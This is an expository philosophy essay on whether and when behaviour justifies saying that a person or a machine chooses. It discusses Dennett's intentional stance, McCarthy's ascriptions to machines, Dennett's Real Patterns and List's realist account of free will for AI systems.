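# When behaviour justifies saying that a human or a machine chooses: the usefulness criterion

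## The question, and three ways of predicting a system

We say that a diner chose the soup, but not that a light switch chose to light the lamp. Yet as far as anyone knows, both work by physical causes. What justifies describing them differently? The question belongs partly to the debate about free will and partly to the philosophy of mind. It also matters in practice, because many machines now fall somewhere between the switch and the diner.

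One well-known answer, which goes back to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), appeals to prediction. If we ascribe to the diner a belief (the soup is hot), a goal (to get warm) and some options (soup, salad, nothing), we can predict her order fairly well, and we would struggle to predict it otherwise. Doing the same for the switch leaves our predictions unchanged. A set of beliefs, goals and options that we ascribe to a system to predict it is an intentional model of that system. ("Intentional" here refers to states that are about something, as a belief is about the soup, and not only to doing things on purpose.) The usefulness criterion is the claim that we may rightly speak of a system as choosing when an intentional model of it is useful for prediction.

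### An argument about light switches

The criterion and the main problem with it both appear in an argument on the internet forum LessWrong. In July 2013 Wildeford (2013), then writing as Peter Hurford, argued in *Why eat less meat?* that anyone who cares about suffering should care about the suffering of farm animals. The post drew about five hundred comments, and one branch of them moved from which creatures matter morally to which things can choose.

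A commenter named Ishaan said that search engines have preferences in a thin sense, since they work to maximise some score. Another commenter, Lumifer, disagreed. Lumifer replied that people speak of preferences where an agent can meaningfully choose between doing one thing and doing another, and that a search engine chooses no more than a piece of code that prints one of two words depending on a random number. Ishaan answered that a search engine could return tomatoes to someone who asks for potatoes, but returns potatoes because, roughly speaking, it wants its results to be useful. Similarly, a person who receives a dollar could tear it up, but puts it in a wallet because they want something. And a light switch could refuse to pass the current, but passes it because it wants current to flow when it is on. Ishaan asked what the difference was, apart from complexity. Lumifer considered the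 sentence about the switch nonsense and asked what it would mean for a switch to want anything.

Ishaan proposed watching what a thing does and then constructing preferences that would explain it. Someone who understands none of the many things an amoeba does may still notice that they all keep its body intact, ascribe to it a preference for not dying, and use that preference to predict what it will do next. Ishaan's point was that this method works for anything. Lumifer's distinction between human choices and machine outputs seemed to Ishaan to reflect the confused picture of free will that people have before they think the matter through. Humans run on the same basic laws as switches, Ishaan argued, so if it is silly to talk about a switch's choices, it is silly to talk about ours too. Lumifer declined to debate free will, but replied that talk of a switch's choices does seem silly, and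 that it was hard to see why talk of a search engine's choices should be any less so.

A third commenter then defended the word "choice", arguing that talk of human choices would seem as silly as talk of a light switch's choices if we understood the causes of human action as well as we understand switches. It does not seem silly now because we lack that understanding. In a later reply, the same commenter insisted that the greater usefulness of treating people as agents with preferences is still a fact about people, and not only about the speaker.

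Ishaan's complaint depended on the term "input-output function". A system's input-output function is the mapping from what it receives to what it does, leaving out how it gets from one to the other. A light switch's function can be fully described by saying that current flows when the switch is up and doesn't when it is down. Nobody could write out a person's function, because what she does on hearing a question depends on a great deal that she has heard before, all of which counts as input. Two systems can have the same input-output function but work differently inside. For example, if one calculator works out each sum and another looks up every answer in a stored table, a user sees no difference.

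### Three stances

The third commenter used Dennett's vocabulary to describe the difference between people and switches. Dennett distinguished three stances, which are strategies for predicting and explaining a system.

Taking the physical stance means predicting a system from its physical state and the laws of nature. A fielder does this when he sees a ball in flight and runs to where it will land, and an engineer does it when she calculates how far a strip of two bonded metals will bend as a room warms. The strategy works for everything in principle, but predicting a cat this way, let alone a person, requires more data and calculation than anyone can manage.

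The design stance takes less work. It predicts what a system will do from what its parts are for, assuming that they work. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven can expect it to ring at seven without knowing whether it has springs or a chip inside. But the assumption can fail. If somebody heats a mercury thermometer to 500 °C, knowing what thermometers are for doesn't help predict what happens next, and one has to go back to the physics of glass and boiling metal.

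The intentional stance also ignores the parts. In Dennett's procedure, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. His favourite illustration was a chess computer, whose opponents do well to assume that it is trying to win. Similarly, if Mary comes out of a cinema hungry and knows of a restaurant down the road, we predict, without looking at her brain, that she will go there. Because this prediction comes from a standard of rationality rather than a record of what Mary has done on other evenings, the stance can work in situations that nobody has seen her in before.

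Anyone can take any of these stances towards anything. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay on how to make sense of language models, grants that one can apply the intentional stance even to a hammer. Doing so generates no new information, and the design stance makes better sense of the tool. The same is true of the light switch. Ishaan was therefore right that one can describe a switch as wanting things, but the description meets the usefulness criterion only if it helps us understand or predict the switch.

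### Map and territory

By this point Ishaan and the third commenter agreed on nearly everything but still thought they disagreed. Ishaan had already described the disagreement using a distinction that LessWrong's writers often use, between the map, which is our model of something, and the territory, which is the thing itself. People confuse the two when they mistake a feature of the model for a feature of the thing, for example by expecting a road to be red because the atlas prints it in red.

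Ishaan held that agency is part of our map. On this view, we can model a switch as having choices and a person as having none, so the word "choice" marks no deep difference between them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that jbkjr posted on LessWrong in August 2021, bluntly makes the same point that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system "is" an agent. A comment under the essay adds that the same is true of whether anything "is" anything. If so, the point is much less troubling, because "choice" is then part of our map in the same way as "mountain" and "lamp", and nobody thinks this makes it unimportant whether we call a lamp a mountain.

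The third commenter granted that anyone may take either stance towards a person or a switch. But the commenter called it a "fact about the territory" that the intentional stance helps with people and not with switches, since we don't decide how well a stance works. Ishaan more or less accepted this. Ishaan had objected to a hard line between things that choose and things that do not, but did not object to a spectrum on which search engines come a little below people.

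The exchange ended there, amicably but too soon, because the third commenter's two claims conflict. Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of the causes inside a system that is good enough to predict the system without ascribing beliefs or goals to it. Any electrician has it for light switches, but nobody has it for people. Suppose a physiologist acquires it overnight for her neighbour. If choice talk is silly for anyone with that understanding, then in the morning she should stop saying that he chooses to walk his dog. But the neighbour hasn't changed. Whatever made the intentional stance useful for predicting him is still there, and the postman, who knows no physiology, still uses it with perfect success. Perhaps the word "choice" depended all along on the physiologist's ignorance, and described her as much as him. Or perhaps it described something about the neighbour, in which case it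 is hard to see why learning more about him should oblige her to stop using it.

One might try to keep both claims in either of two ways. The first is to say that usefulness is relative to a person but also depends on facts about the thing used. A ladder is useful to someone who cannot otherwise reach a shelf, and it is a fact about the ladder that it is long enough. The second is to rely on the word "seem", since a way of talking can seem silly to an expert and still be true. Neither settles whether "choice" describes the system itself or the situation of the person describing it, and philosophers who accept everything so far still disagree about this.

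### Determinism

Ishaan thought the dispute could not be settled without discussing free will. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Compatibilists hold that people can make free choices even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this.

*Mystery Agency*, a philosophical paper on how to evaluate an agent's options, describes the intuitive incompatibilist worry that we have no choice if our actions are determined. Normal people cannot influence the laws of nature or the distant past, so they seem to have a choice only if nothing determines their actions. But we do not regard a rational choice as a random event either. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a compatibilist reply in discussing Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about an agent whose decision someone else has predicted.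 He considers a version in which earlier causes fully determine what the agent will do and also leave the imperfect evidence that the predictor uses. Such an agent lacks what Schwarz calls strong libertarian freedom, roughly the power to have acted differently given the same earlier causes. He argues that it does not follow that the agent has no real choice. Philosophers dispute whether such freedom is even coherent, and almost nobody believes that robots have it, yet robots still face decisions.

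Whether or not Schwarz's reply succeeds, determinism is a poor way to distinguish the diner from the switch, because if it is true, it applies to both. Nor would its being false help much. If Lumifer's scrap of code were connected to a truly random source, nothing would determine which word it printed, yet it still would not look like something that chooses. The Do the Math blog post *Decisions, Decisions* places the "decisions" of electrons, rocks, seeds, storms, microbes, ants and humans on one continuum of complexity, and finds that none of them escapes physical law. One can accept all of that and still ask whether an intentional model becomes worth using somewhere along the continuum.

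### Two questions and four views

Does a difference in behaviour justify a difference in stance? Does the same behaviour require the same stance? These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one does not answer the other.

The argument on LessWrong was about the difference between people and switches. Any two systems behave differently in some way, so different behaviour is not enough to justify different stances. A kettle and an alarm clock behave differently, for example, but the design stance works well for both. The difference has to make an intentional model useful. Ishaan gave a fair description of the behaviour that does this: the system systematically brings about certain outcomes in a diverse array of situations, so we can predict it from the outcome without fully understanding the mechanism. A hungry person who finds one restaurant shut will look for another, whereas a switch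 does nothing about a broken wire.

This does not settle whether a human and a machine that behave the same way should both be treated as choosers. Someone may hold that people's behaviour justifies treating them as choosers, yet deny that the same behaviour would justify it for a machine, because what goes on inside counts too. People can take two stances towards the same behaviour. Veit and Browning (2022), in *Social Robots and the Intentional Stance*, discuss robots shaped like humans or animals, which people regard as mere designed artefacts yet willingly interact with as though they were real agents. Veit and Browning argue that Dennett's distinction between the design stance and the intentional stance helps to resolve this puzzle. But this concerns what people do, and leaves open whether both stances are equally justified.

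Everyday cases are of little help here because the systems in them match only briefly. A receptionist who says "one moment, please" and a recording of the same words behave alike for about a second. A caller who learns which is which rightly changes her expectations, but she would have found out anyway by asking a question. The hard case is a pair of systems that would respond identically to every possible input and differ only internally. An intentional model predicts both equally accurately, so the usefulness criterion seems to require the same verdict on both. But an observer who understands the mechanism of only one system might need the intentional model just for the other, so the verdicts could still differ, as with the physiologist and her neighbour.

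Four views give different answers. Dennett holds that a system chooses if we can usefully predict it by treating it as choosing, and that there is no further fact to find. A realist revision keeps this test but takes the explanatory value of an intentional model as evidence of a real capacity to choose, rather than as what that capacity consists in, much as a fever is evidence of an infection. A third view builds on the remark about understanding people as well as we understand switches, and treats talk of choice as a sign that our knowledge of the mechanism is incomplete. Other philosophers hold that the same behaviour can occur with or without a mind, so no amount of success in predicting a system could show that it chooses.

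## The view that a system chooses if it is usefully predicted as choosing

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. His answer contains most of what later became the usefulness criterion.

### Predicting a chess computer

To use the physical stance, one would have to trace the energy of each keystroke through the machine until it printed a reply. That would involve too many variables to calculate, so people usually keep this stance for breakdowns with a single cause, such as when the machine doesn't answer because nobody has plugged it in.

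A player who knew the program could instead take the design stance and predict the same move by following the program's instructions, provided that nothing broke. She could do this at several levels, taking as her smallest parts either routines that generate strategies and test their consequences, or multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. But Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

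The player can still ask what a good player would do in the machine's place. She assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so it will find the most rational move. She then ascribes goals, constraints and information to it. Its goals are checkmate, winning pieces and defending its own, each with some weight. Its constraints are the rules and the starting position. Its information includes where the pieces now stand, and perhaps also that its opponent can't see four moves ahead or is too fond of exchanging knights for bishops. She works out the most rational move given all this and predicts that the machine will make it.

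Suppose the player attacks the computer's queen with a pawn. The rules may allow the computer thirty replies, but most of them lose a queen for a pawn. If she assumes that the computer wants to keep its pieces and has registered where the pawn is, only a few replies make sense. It can move the queen to safety, take the pawn, or perhaps ignore the threat and give check. The player has ruled out most of the legal moves without knowing anything about how the machine works inside. She often can't narrow them down further. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, reckoned that a typical position offers perhaps half a dozen moves worth considering. The legal moves are the computer's options, and together with the goal and belief she has assumed, they give the player a complete intentional model.

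The player's prediction can go wrong in several ways. She may be mistaken about what the machine has registered or what its goals are. Even if she is right about both, they may not single out one best move, or she may be worse at chess than the machine and draw the wrong conclusion from them. The program may also have a flaw. If it stops looking ahead one move too soon, it will fall into a trap that a rational player would have seen. She cannot predict this from the intentional model, just as she could not predict a blown fuse from the design stance. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious" and thought it a credit to programmers that they came true often enough to be worth making.

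The model is still useful to the weaker player, however. Someone who plays a far stronger opponent can't predict the next move, but she can predict with some confidence that she will lose, because she knows her opponent is trying to win.

### A mouse, a cat and some cheese

The same procedure works for mice, which nobody designed to play a game. In Dennett's example, a mouse can see a cat at a mousehole to its left and a piece of cheese at another to its right. We ascribe to it beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to eat the cheese and avoid the cat. It has two options, and we predict that it will go right. We can predict this without having read about maze experiments or knowing how anyone has trained this mouse.

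To predict what the mouse will do, we must also assume that it acts on what follows from its beliefs. From "there is a cat on the left" and "if there is a cat on the left, I had better not go left", it has to conclude that it had better not go left, though we needn't imagine it reciting logic. Without this assumption, we could not rule out its doing something utterly stupid, and we could predict nothing from its beliefs. This is why someone taking Dennett's stance assumes from the start that a system is rational, and lowers that estimate only when the system behaves less rationally than expected.

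The psychologist B. F. Skinner hoped to find laws that linked stimuli to responses without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett challenged this with a thought experiment about a mouse that has learned to get food by taking exactly four steps forward and pressing a bar with its nose. Someone then moves the bar an inch further away. If the law linked a stimulus to bodily movements, the mouse should take four steps and jab its nose into empty air. Anyone who thinks that the mouse wants food and expects to get it from the bar will predict a fifth step. Few people would expect the mouse to stop after four.

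Skinner complained that talk of beliefs and desires fits any data too easily. If the mouse goes left after all, we can say that it did not see the cat. Dennett admitted that when a person surprises us, we first suppose that he did not hear or did not know, and we doubt his rationality only as a last resort. But the predictions are not empty, because they can turn out to be wrong. Dennett offered to bet money that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The prediction does not, however, explain how mathematicians multiply. When we take the intentional stance, we assume their competence, so Dennett conceded that its success confirms no particular account of how a system works inside.

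### From "as if" to "is"

Dennett's claim in 1971 was modest. He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has them. Anyone who dislikes the word "belief" can speak of a computer's information store instead and make the same predictions. He also put "choose" in inverted commas when he wrote that the computer would choose the most rational move.

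He also called the decision to adopt the stance "pragmatic", and neither right nor wrong in itself. A chess player can refuse to adopt it and accept losing to the machine. One person can also, without contradiction, take the intentional stance towards a computer when playing against it, the design stance when improving it, and the physical stance when repairing it. A person can adopt the intentional stance whatever the machine is made of, whether or not it is conscious, and whether or not physical causes determine its operations.

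So far, usefulness justifies treating a system as if it chooses, but not saying that it does. A navigator may find it useful to treat the stars as points on a great sphere that turns around the Earth, but she would be wrong to conclude that the sphere exists. In 1981, Dennett took the further step from usefulness to truth for belief. He now held that being a true believer is just being a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts. He defined an intentional system as one that is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way. In his later handbook chapter *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), quoted in Thellman and Ziemke's *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (2019), the phrase is "usefully and voluminously predictable".

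"Usefully" excludes predictions we already had, such as the prediction that a lectern will stay where it is because it wants to. "Voluminously" means that there must be many predictions in many situations, so one account that happens to fit a system is not enough.

Predictive success did not make talk of the navigator's sphere true, but Dennett would say that talk of beliefs makes a different kind of claim. Talk of the sphere posits an object, which astronomers have looked for and not found. On his view, saying that Mary believes the restaurant is open describes how her behaviour fits together, without positing a sentence stored in her head, and there is no better evidence for that description than its success. The test also places heavy demands on a system's internal organisation, because a system that passes it in many different situations has to take in a good deal about its surroundings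 and use it. This is compatible with what he had conceded in 1971, since success shows that some suitable organisation is present without showing which.

All of this concerns belief and desire, while the usefulness criterion concerns choice. To get from one to the other, those who apply the criterion have to argue roughly as follows:

1. An intentional model predicts a system by taking its options and working out which of them best serves its goals, given its beliefs.
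2. Anyone who predicts a system in this way therefore predicts it as choosing.
3. Such predictions are useful and plentiful for this system.
4. All there is to choosing is being usefully and voluminously predictable as choosing.
5. Therefore this system chooses.

The first two steps describe Dennett's procedure, and the third has to be checked by observation. The fourth adds to Dennett's account by replacing "believing" with "choosing" in his claim. The LessWrong commenter who defended choice talk for people relied on something like this step. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* similarly extends Dennett's account to agency, advising readers to ask how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent.

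The fourth step is a natural addition to what Dennett says about belief, since it would be strange to grant that a system has beliefs, goals and options, and regularly takes the option that best serves its goals given its beliefs, but deny that it chooses. Someone could still accept everything Dennett says about belief and reject this step, for instance because they think that choosing also requires more than one option to be really open.

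### McCarthy's reservation clerk

The computer scientist John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, supplied some of what the fourth step needs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he proposed calling a machine's output a deliberate action if the output would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. He treated free action similarly. Suppose a theory ascribes beliefs to a machine, and its actions come from beliefs of the form "I should do X now". An action was free, relative to that theory, if the machine would not have performed it had the belief been "I shouldn't do X now".

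We can apply this test to the chess computer by keeping the position on the board fixed and changing only which move the computer rates best. It then makes a different move. The light switch has no corresponding state that we could change while leaving the lever where it is. McCarthy required a theory to allow this kind of change, in which we vary one component and hold the others fixed.

Nobody knows what the world would have been like if the computer had judged otherwise, but McCarthy argued that this is no objection because nobody needs to know. Two ski instructors, for example, may disagree about why a pupil fell. One says that he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and the other blames the way he placed his weight. They watch a film of the fall and agree that it was the knees. They can settle the matter because they share a theory of skiing, and neither has to imagine an entire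 world in which the pupil skied better. Whether an action was free likewise has a definite answer within a theory. People may still argue about whether to accept the theory, and the usefulness criterion provides a test for that.

McCarthy asked whether ascribing a mental quality to a machine is legitimate as well as whether it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it. As an example of a statement that might or might not be legitimate, he gave a customer's complaint that a machine knows he wants a reservation to Boston and can give it to him, but won't.

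When we use this sentence about a human clerk, it implies that she has understood the request, that there is a seat she has the authority to book, and that her aims are what stop her from booking it. The sentence is legitimate for a booking program if it gives us the same information, for example because the program has the request on record and could issue the ticket, but is holding seats back for passengers with connections. If the program has lost its link to the airline, the sentence is false, because the program can't book the seat.

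McCarthy illustrated usefulness with a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer's time among many users. A user complains that the system will not run his job. Perhaps the system believes that he doesn't want to run it, that he has just run it, or that he has used up his quota. A technician can often test these explanations with little understanding of how the system works, and she may look at the code only to find out where the false belief comes from.

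An ascription can meet either of McCarthy's two conditions without meeting the other. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a few beliefs even to a thermostat, although nobody needs them to study thermostats. Conversely, someone who says that a seedling on the windowsill wants the light can predict which way it will bend, but we learn much less from "wants" about the seedling than we would about a person, who might want the light and still draw the curtains because she had a headache. The usefulness criterion keeps only McCarthy's second condition, so it is stricter than he was about thermostats and may be more lenient about seedlings.

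McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs apply even to a program whose complete text we have. We usually can't observe its current state, a simulation of it might run a billion times too slowly, and no finite number of simulations would establish a general truth about what it does. McCarthy said openly that these reasons all come from limits on what we can find out and use. This also invites the objection that, if the ascriptions are useful because of those limits, their usefulness may be evidence only about us and not about the machine.

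### Nine hundred dots

Dennett had already denied this in *True Believers* (1981). He held, as the LessWrong commenter later did, that how well the intentional stance works is an objective fact, and he defended the claim with a story about Martians who can predict people from physics alone. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he tried to say what that fact consists in, starting from six printed frames of dots.

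Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, repeating along every row to make five black squares with white gaps between them. Dennett called this pattern "bar code". The program also added random noise, in different amounts, so that some dots were exceptions to the pattern. In frame D the squares are almost perfect. In frames A and C, with 25% noise, they are speckled but easy to see. Frame F has so much noise that nobody could tell it from a random scatter.

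A sender could describe one of these frames to somebody who can't see it by giving the colour of every dot in turn. This takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Dennett calls such a list the bit map, and it works equally well for any frame. Alternatively, the sender could say "bar code" and then list the exceptions. If the second message is shorter, the frame contains a real pattern, which is a regularity that allows a description of the data shorter than listing them item by item.

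The number of bits saved depends on the amount of noise. The crudest way to list the exceptions is to give each one's position, which takes ten bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one of 1,024 positions. Nine exceptions then take 90 bits, but ninety take 900, which leaves no saving. A better code uses the fact that exceptions are rarer than ordinary dots. If a fraction p of the dots has the wrong colour, the shortest list of exceptions takes on average about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p).

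| Dots of the wrong colour | Exceptions | Cost at ten bits each | Cost with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 bits | about 73 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 900 bits | about 422 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | about 730 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

The message also has to include a description of bar code. If that takes another fifty bits, the message for a frame with 25% noise is about 780 bits long, which is still shorter than the 900-bit bit map. The pattern is therefore real, even though a quarter of the dots break it. At 50% noise the message is 950 bits long, so the bit map is shorter. Each dot is then as likely to be wrong as right, so knowing the bar code pattern doesn't help to predict it. For the same reason, Dennett was unwilling to say that frame F secretly contains the pattern, although the same program printed it.

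According to Dennett, a pattern is real if a shorter description of the data exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If we translated one of the noisier frames into letters and digits, hardly anyone would notice the bars, but the shorter description would still exist.

In the case of people, the data are the things a person does, the intentional model corresponds to bar code, and the wrong predictions are the exceptions. The diner does not always order what would best serve her goals given her beliefs, but a description that mentions those beliefs and goals and then lists her lapses is far shorter than a record of every movement she makes. For the light switch, "current flows when the lever is up" is already about as short as a description can be. Adding that the switch wants the current to flow makes the description longer without removing any exceptions. McCarthy had included a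 similar preference in his own criteria. Of two ascriptions that account for the same behaviour, he chose the more economical one, partly to avoid ascribing beliefs to stones.

The example of the dots also applies to the pair of systems that respond identically but differ inside. Dennett printed a second set of frames by a different process. He scattered black dots so that they clustered around five positions, then repeatedly let small groups of neighbouring dots take on their majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appeared, although the program contained no instruction to print bars. A careful observer could still tell the two sets apart by where the edges fall. Dennett argued that it can be rational to ignore this difference and describe both as bar code. By the same reasoning, two systems with the same pattern of choices both choose, whatever produces the pattern.

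### Perfect knowledge of the physics

The dots show that a pattern can exist without an observer, but not that an intentional description is still worth having when one knows the physics completely. To argue for that, Dennett used the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off, and one rule determines its next state. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. Because nothing is hidden or random, anyone who applies the rule patiently can predict any future state of the grid.

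A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer and play chess against itself. One estimate puts the size of such a machine at about ten trillion cells. Someone who did not know what it was would see only flickering dots, and to predict them she would have to compute trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knew that it was playing chess could work out White's most likely move in her head and predict from that which cells would light up. She would run a small risk of being wrong, since the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break it, but she would save an enormous amount of work.

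The second observer knows no more about the physics than the first. Her shortcut works because of how these cells are arranged, and it would fail on most arrangements. In that sense, usefulness is a fact about the system. But she needs the shortcut only because calculating is laborious, and a being that could calculate without effort would gain nothing from it. Dennett's argument therefore better supports the claim that the pattern exists than the claim that describing it is useful, because its usefulness still depends on how easily an observer can calculate. A defender of the criterion can accept this by defining "choice" in terms of the pattern and treating usefulness to ordinary observers as the usual evidence that the pattern exists.

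Observers also have some freedom about which pattern to use. Suppose Jones bets on the dots in a frame with 25% noise by following bar code, and is right three times out of four. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is right more often, but he has to do much more calculation for each bet. Both of them make money, and Jones can fairly say that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion. Astrologers can't say the same, since, as Dennett remarked, people have got rich by selling astrological patterns but not by betting on them.

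With people, this freedom has an uncomfortable consequence, which Dennett accepted. Brown and Jones now each have an intentional model of a woman called Ella. The models attribute mostly the same beliefs and desires to her, and over the years they predict her about equally well, though they fail on different occasions. Brown's model predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones's predicts that she won't. If she does, Dennett argued, that wouldn't show that Brown had understood her and Jones had not. Jones may count the event as noise, on the same principle Brown used when Ella ordered steak and not lobster. Bad models can still be refuted, because their defenders have to invent wilder and wilder excuses. But two good models may differ even about a case like this, and Dennett held that no deeper fact need settle which of them describes what Ella really believed. If choice is a pattern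 of the same kind, there may sometimes be no fact about which of two choices a person made, even when everyone agrees on what she did.

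## The view that usefulness is evidence of a real capacity to choose

Readers who cannot believe that there might be no fact about what Ella decided may prefer the version of the criterion proposed by Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) keeps Dennett's test but rejects his claim that whatever passes it is "by definition" an intentional system. List thinks this claim makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer. In his realist version, the explanatory value of an intentional model is evidence that a system has a real capacity to choose, but the capacity does not consist in our finding the model valuable.

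### Evidence and what it is evidence of

List's example is his driving licence. The licence indicates that he can drive, but it is not the ability itself. He could presumably drive the day before it arrived, and he would still have it if he lost his sight tomorrow. He makes a similar comparison with physics. We can explain a great deal about how things move by assuming that gravity exists, and this success is evidence that it does, but nobody concludes that gravity consists in that success.

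On List's definition, unlike Dennett's, the capacity to choose and the evidence for it can exist without each other. This helps with the case of the physiologist who learned overnight how her neighbour works. She no longer needs to ascribe goals to him to predict that he will walk his dog, but this gives her no reason to think that he has stopped choosing to. Similarly, a woman who has often been a passenger in List's car doesn't need to see his licence to know that he can drive.

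In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List argues from two premises. The first is that our best explanations of human behaviour depict people as agents with goals, alternatives and control over their actions, and that this depiction is indispensable and compatible with the rest of science. The second is that we are at least provisionally entitled to think something real if it is indispensable to our best explanations and compatible with the rest of science. Together, these premises imply that we may provisionally take people's choices to be real. List compares choice with unemployment, which is real even though it does not appear in quantum mechanics.

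"Indispensable" is a stronger word than "useful". The navigator who treats the stars as points on a turning sphere finds the sphere useful, but astronomers can explain the night sky without it, and it conflicts with what they know about how far away the stars are. List's argument therefore gives her no reason to believe in the sphere. The argument could also fail for people, since List says he would have to withdraw his conclusion if scientists found better explanations of human behaviour that didn't involve choice.

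### Three conditions

List understands free will as an agent's capacity to choose and control its own actions, so his conditions for free will can also serve as conditions for choosing. He requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control, and assumes that these three conditions, perhaps with some fine-tuning, are sufficient for free will.

A system has intentional agency if it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. On List's thin definitions, a belief represents how things are, and a desire represents how things should be or ranks several ways they might be. Neither has to be conscious. A critic may object that a language model, a program trained to predict text, has no such states and just produces words that fit its input statistically. List answers with an argument from the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who point out that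 accurate beliefs help people with tasks such as playing strategic board games or planning a trip from Prague to Toronto. In the same way, training that rewards only good predictions may produce internal states that represent the world, because such states improve predictions. Whether a given model has them is then largely an empirical matter. List also cites a 2023 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark found units inside language models that reliably encoded places and dates.

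The second condition is that the system has more than one course of action open to it. Dennett did not require this in some of his writings. He pointed to Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church. We still regard Luther as acting freely. List thinks Luther could have renounced his criticism, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

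He also argues that anyone who uses an intentional model has already assumed that the agent had alternatives. A political scientist who explains why someone voted for the Greens assumes that several parties were on the ballot and that the voter picked one by comparing them in terms of what she wanted. Without the other parties, there would be nothing for her preferences to explain. People often ask the same kind of question about machines, as when an investigator asks why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping.

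Causal control requires that the system's intentional states are what make the difference to its actions. List spells this out with two counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen in circumstances other than the actual ones. A person's mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if

1. without that mental state, the person would not perform the action, and
2. with that mental state, in other similar circumstances, the person would also perform it.

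When List votes "yes" in a committee, he raises his arm because he intends to vote "yes". Without the intention he would have left his arm on the table, and with it he would have raised his arm even if he had been sitting in another chair. So the movement depended on his intention. The exact state of his brain at that moment produced the movement, but it is probably too detailed to be what the movement depended on. If one neuron had fired a little later, his brain would have been in a different state, but he would still have intended to vote "yes" and raised his arm.

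McCarthy tests whether a machine's action is deliberate by asking whether its output would have differed if its intentions had been different, which is close to the first of these counterfactuals. List's condition for a machine goes further by comparing possible causes. On his account, a program has causal control if and only if citing its goals and representations is sometimes a more informative or economical way to explain what it does than citing the steps of its algorithm. The controller is then the whole system that the computer is running. List does not ascribe free will to the computer's hardware, just as he does not ascribe it to a brain.

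### How two options can be open in a deterministic world

The second condition looks incompatible with determinism, which leaves only one future possible. Some compatibilists avoid the problem by saying that a person could have done otherwise as long as she would have succeeded had she tried. McCarthy's account of free action has a similar conditional form. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, considers this solution too easy. Someone with a deep obsession may be psychologically incapable of trying to do anything but act on it. It may still be true that she would succeed at something else if she tried, but we would not ordinarily say that she can do it.

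List wants it to be unconditionally possible for the agent to do otherwise, and he derives this from the difference between two levels of description. A microstate is a complete description of a system's physical state. A macrostate is a coarser description, here one that includes the agent's beliefs, goals and surroundings but not her individual neurons. Many microstates realise the same macrostate, just as many arrangements of molecules give a room the same temperature.

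Suppose the diner has only two possible microstates at noon, *a* and *b*. They differ in some detail of her brain that doesn't affect what she believes or wants. The laws of physics always turn *a* into *c* and *b* into *d*.

| Microstate at noon | Macrostate at noon | Microstate a minute later | Macrostate a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | hungry, has read the menu | *c* | orders soup |
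| *b* | hungry, has read the menu | *d* | orders salad |

In the columns of microstates, each state has exactly one successor, so no other option is open. In the columns of macrostates, the same state leads to soup in one row and to salad in the other. The diner's beliefs, goals and surroundings at noon are compatible with ordering either dish, so both orders are agential possibilities for her. An agential possibility is an option that a system's state leaves open when described at the level of beliefs and goals, even if its physical state fixes what it will do.

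In List's formal version, a history *h* gives the system's physical state at each time, and a function σ assigns to each physical state the macrostate it realises. Applying σ at every moment turns *h* into a macro-level history, σ(*h*). Physics is deterministic if any two possible histories that agree up to a time *t* also agree at every later time. The agent can do otherwise at *t* if two possible histories have macro-level versions that agree up to *t* and then differ in what she does. The histories *a*–*c* and *b*–*d* satisfy both definitions, because their physical states already differ at noon but realise the same macrostate.

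### A real ability or missing detail

One objection is that the diner was actually in one of the two microstates. If it was *a*, she was always going to order soup, and the salad was open only in the sense that our description left out which microstate she was in.

In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, Gebharter (2020) made this objection precise with a model of three moments. The system has three possible physical states, 0, 1 and 2, with starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and it stays in whichever one it starts in. At the first two moments, physical states 1 and 2 both realise the same agential state. At the third moment they realise different ones, so the agent's history appears to branch. Someone who knows only that the agent is in the shared state at the second moment should give the two branches probabilities of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

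Gebharter then asks what the starting probabilities could mean. In a deterministic world the system begins in exactly one physical state, so that state should have probability 1 and the others 0. Whichever state that is, only one agential history remains. Probabilities between 0 and 1 make sense only as a measure of what somebody doesn't know. Gebharter concludes that List's construction may explain why an agent would feel free, but not how she could be free.

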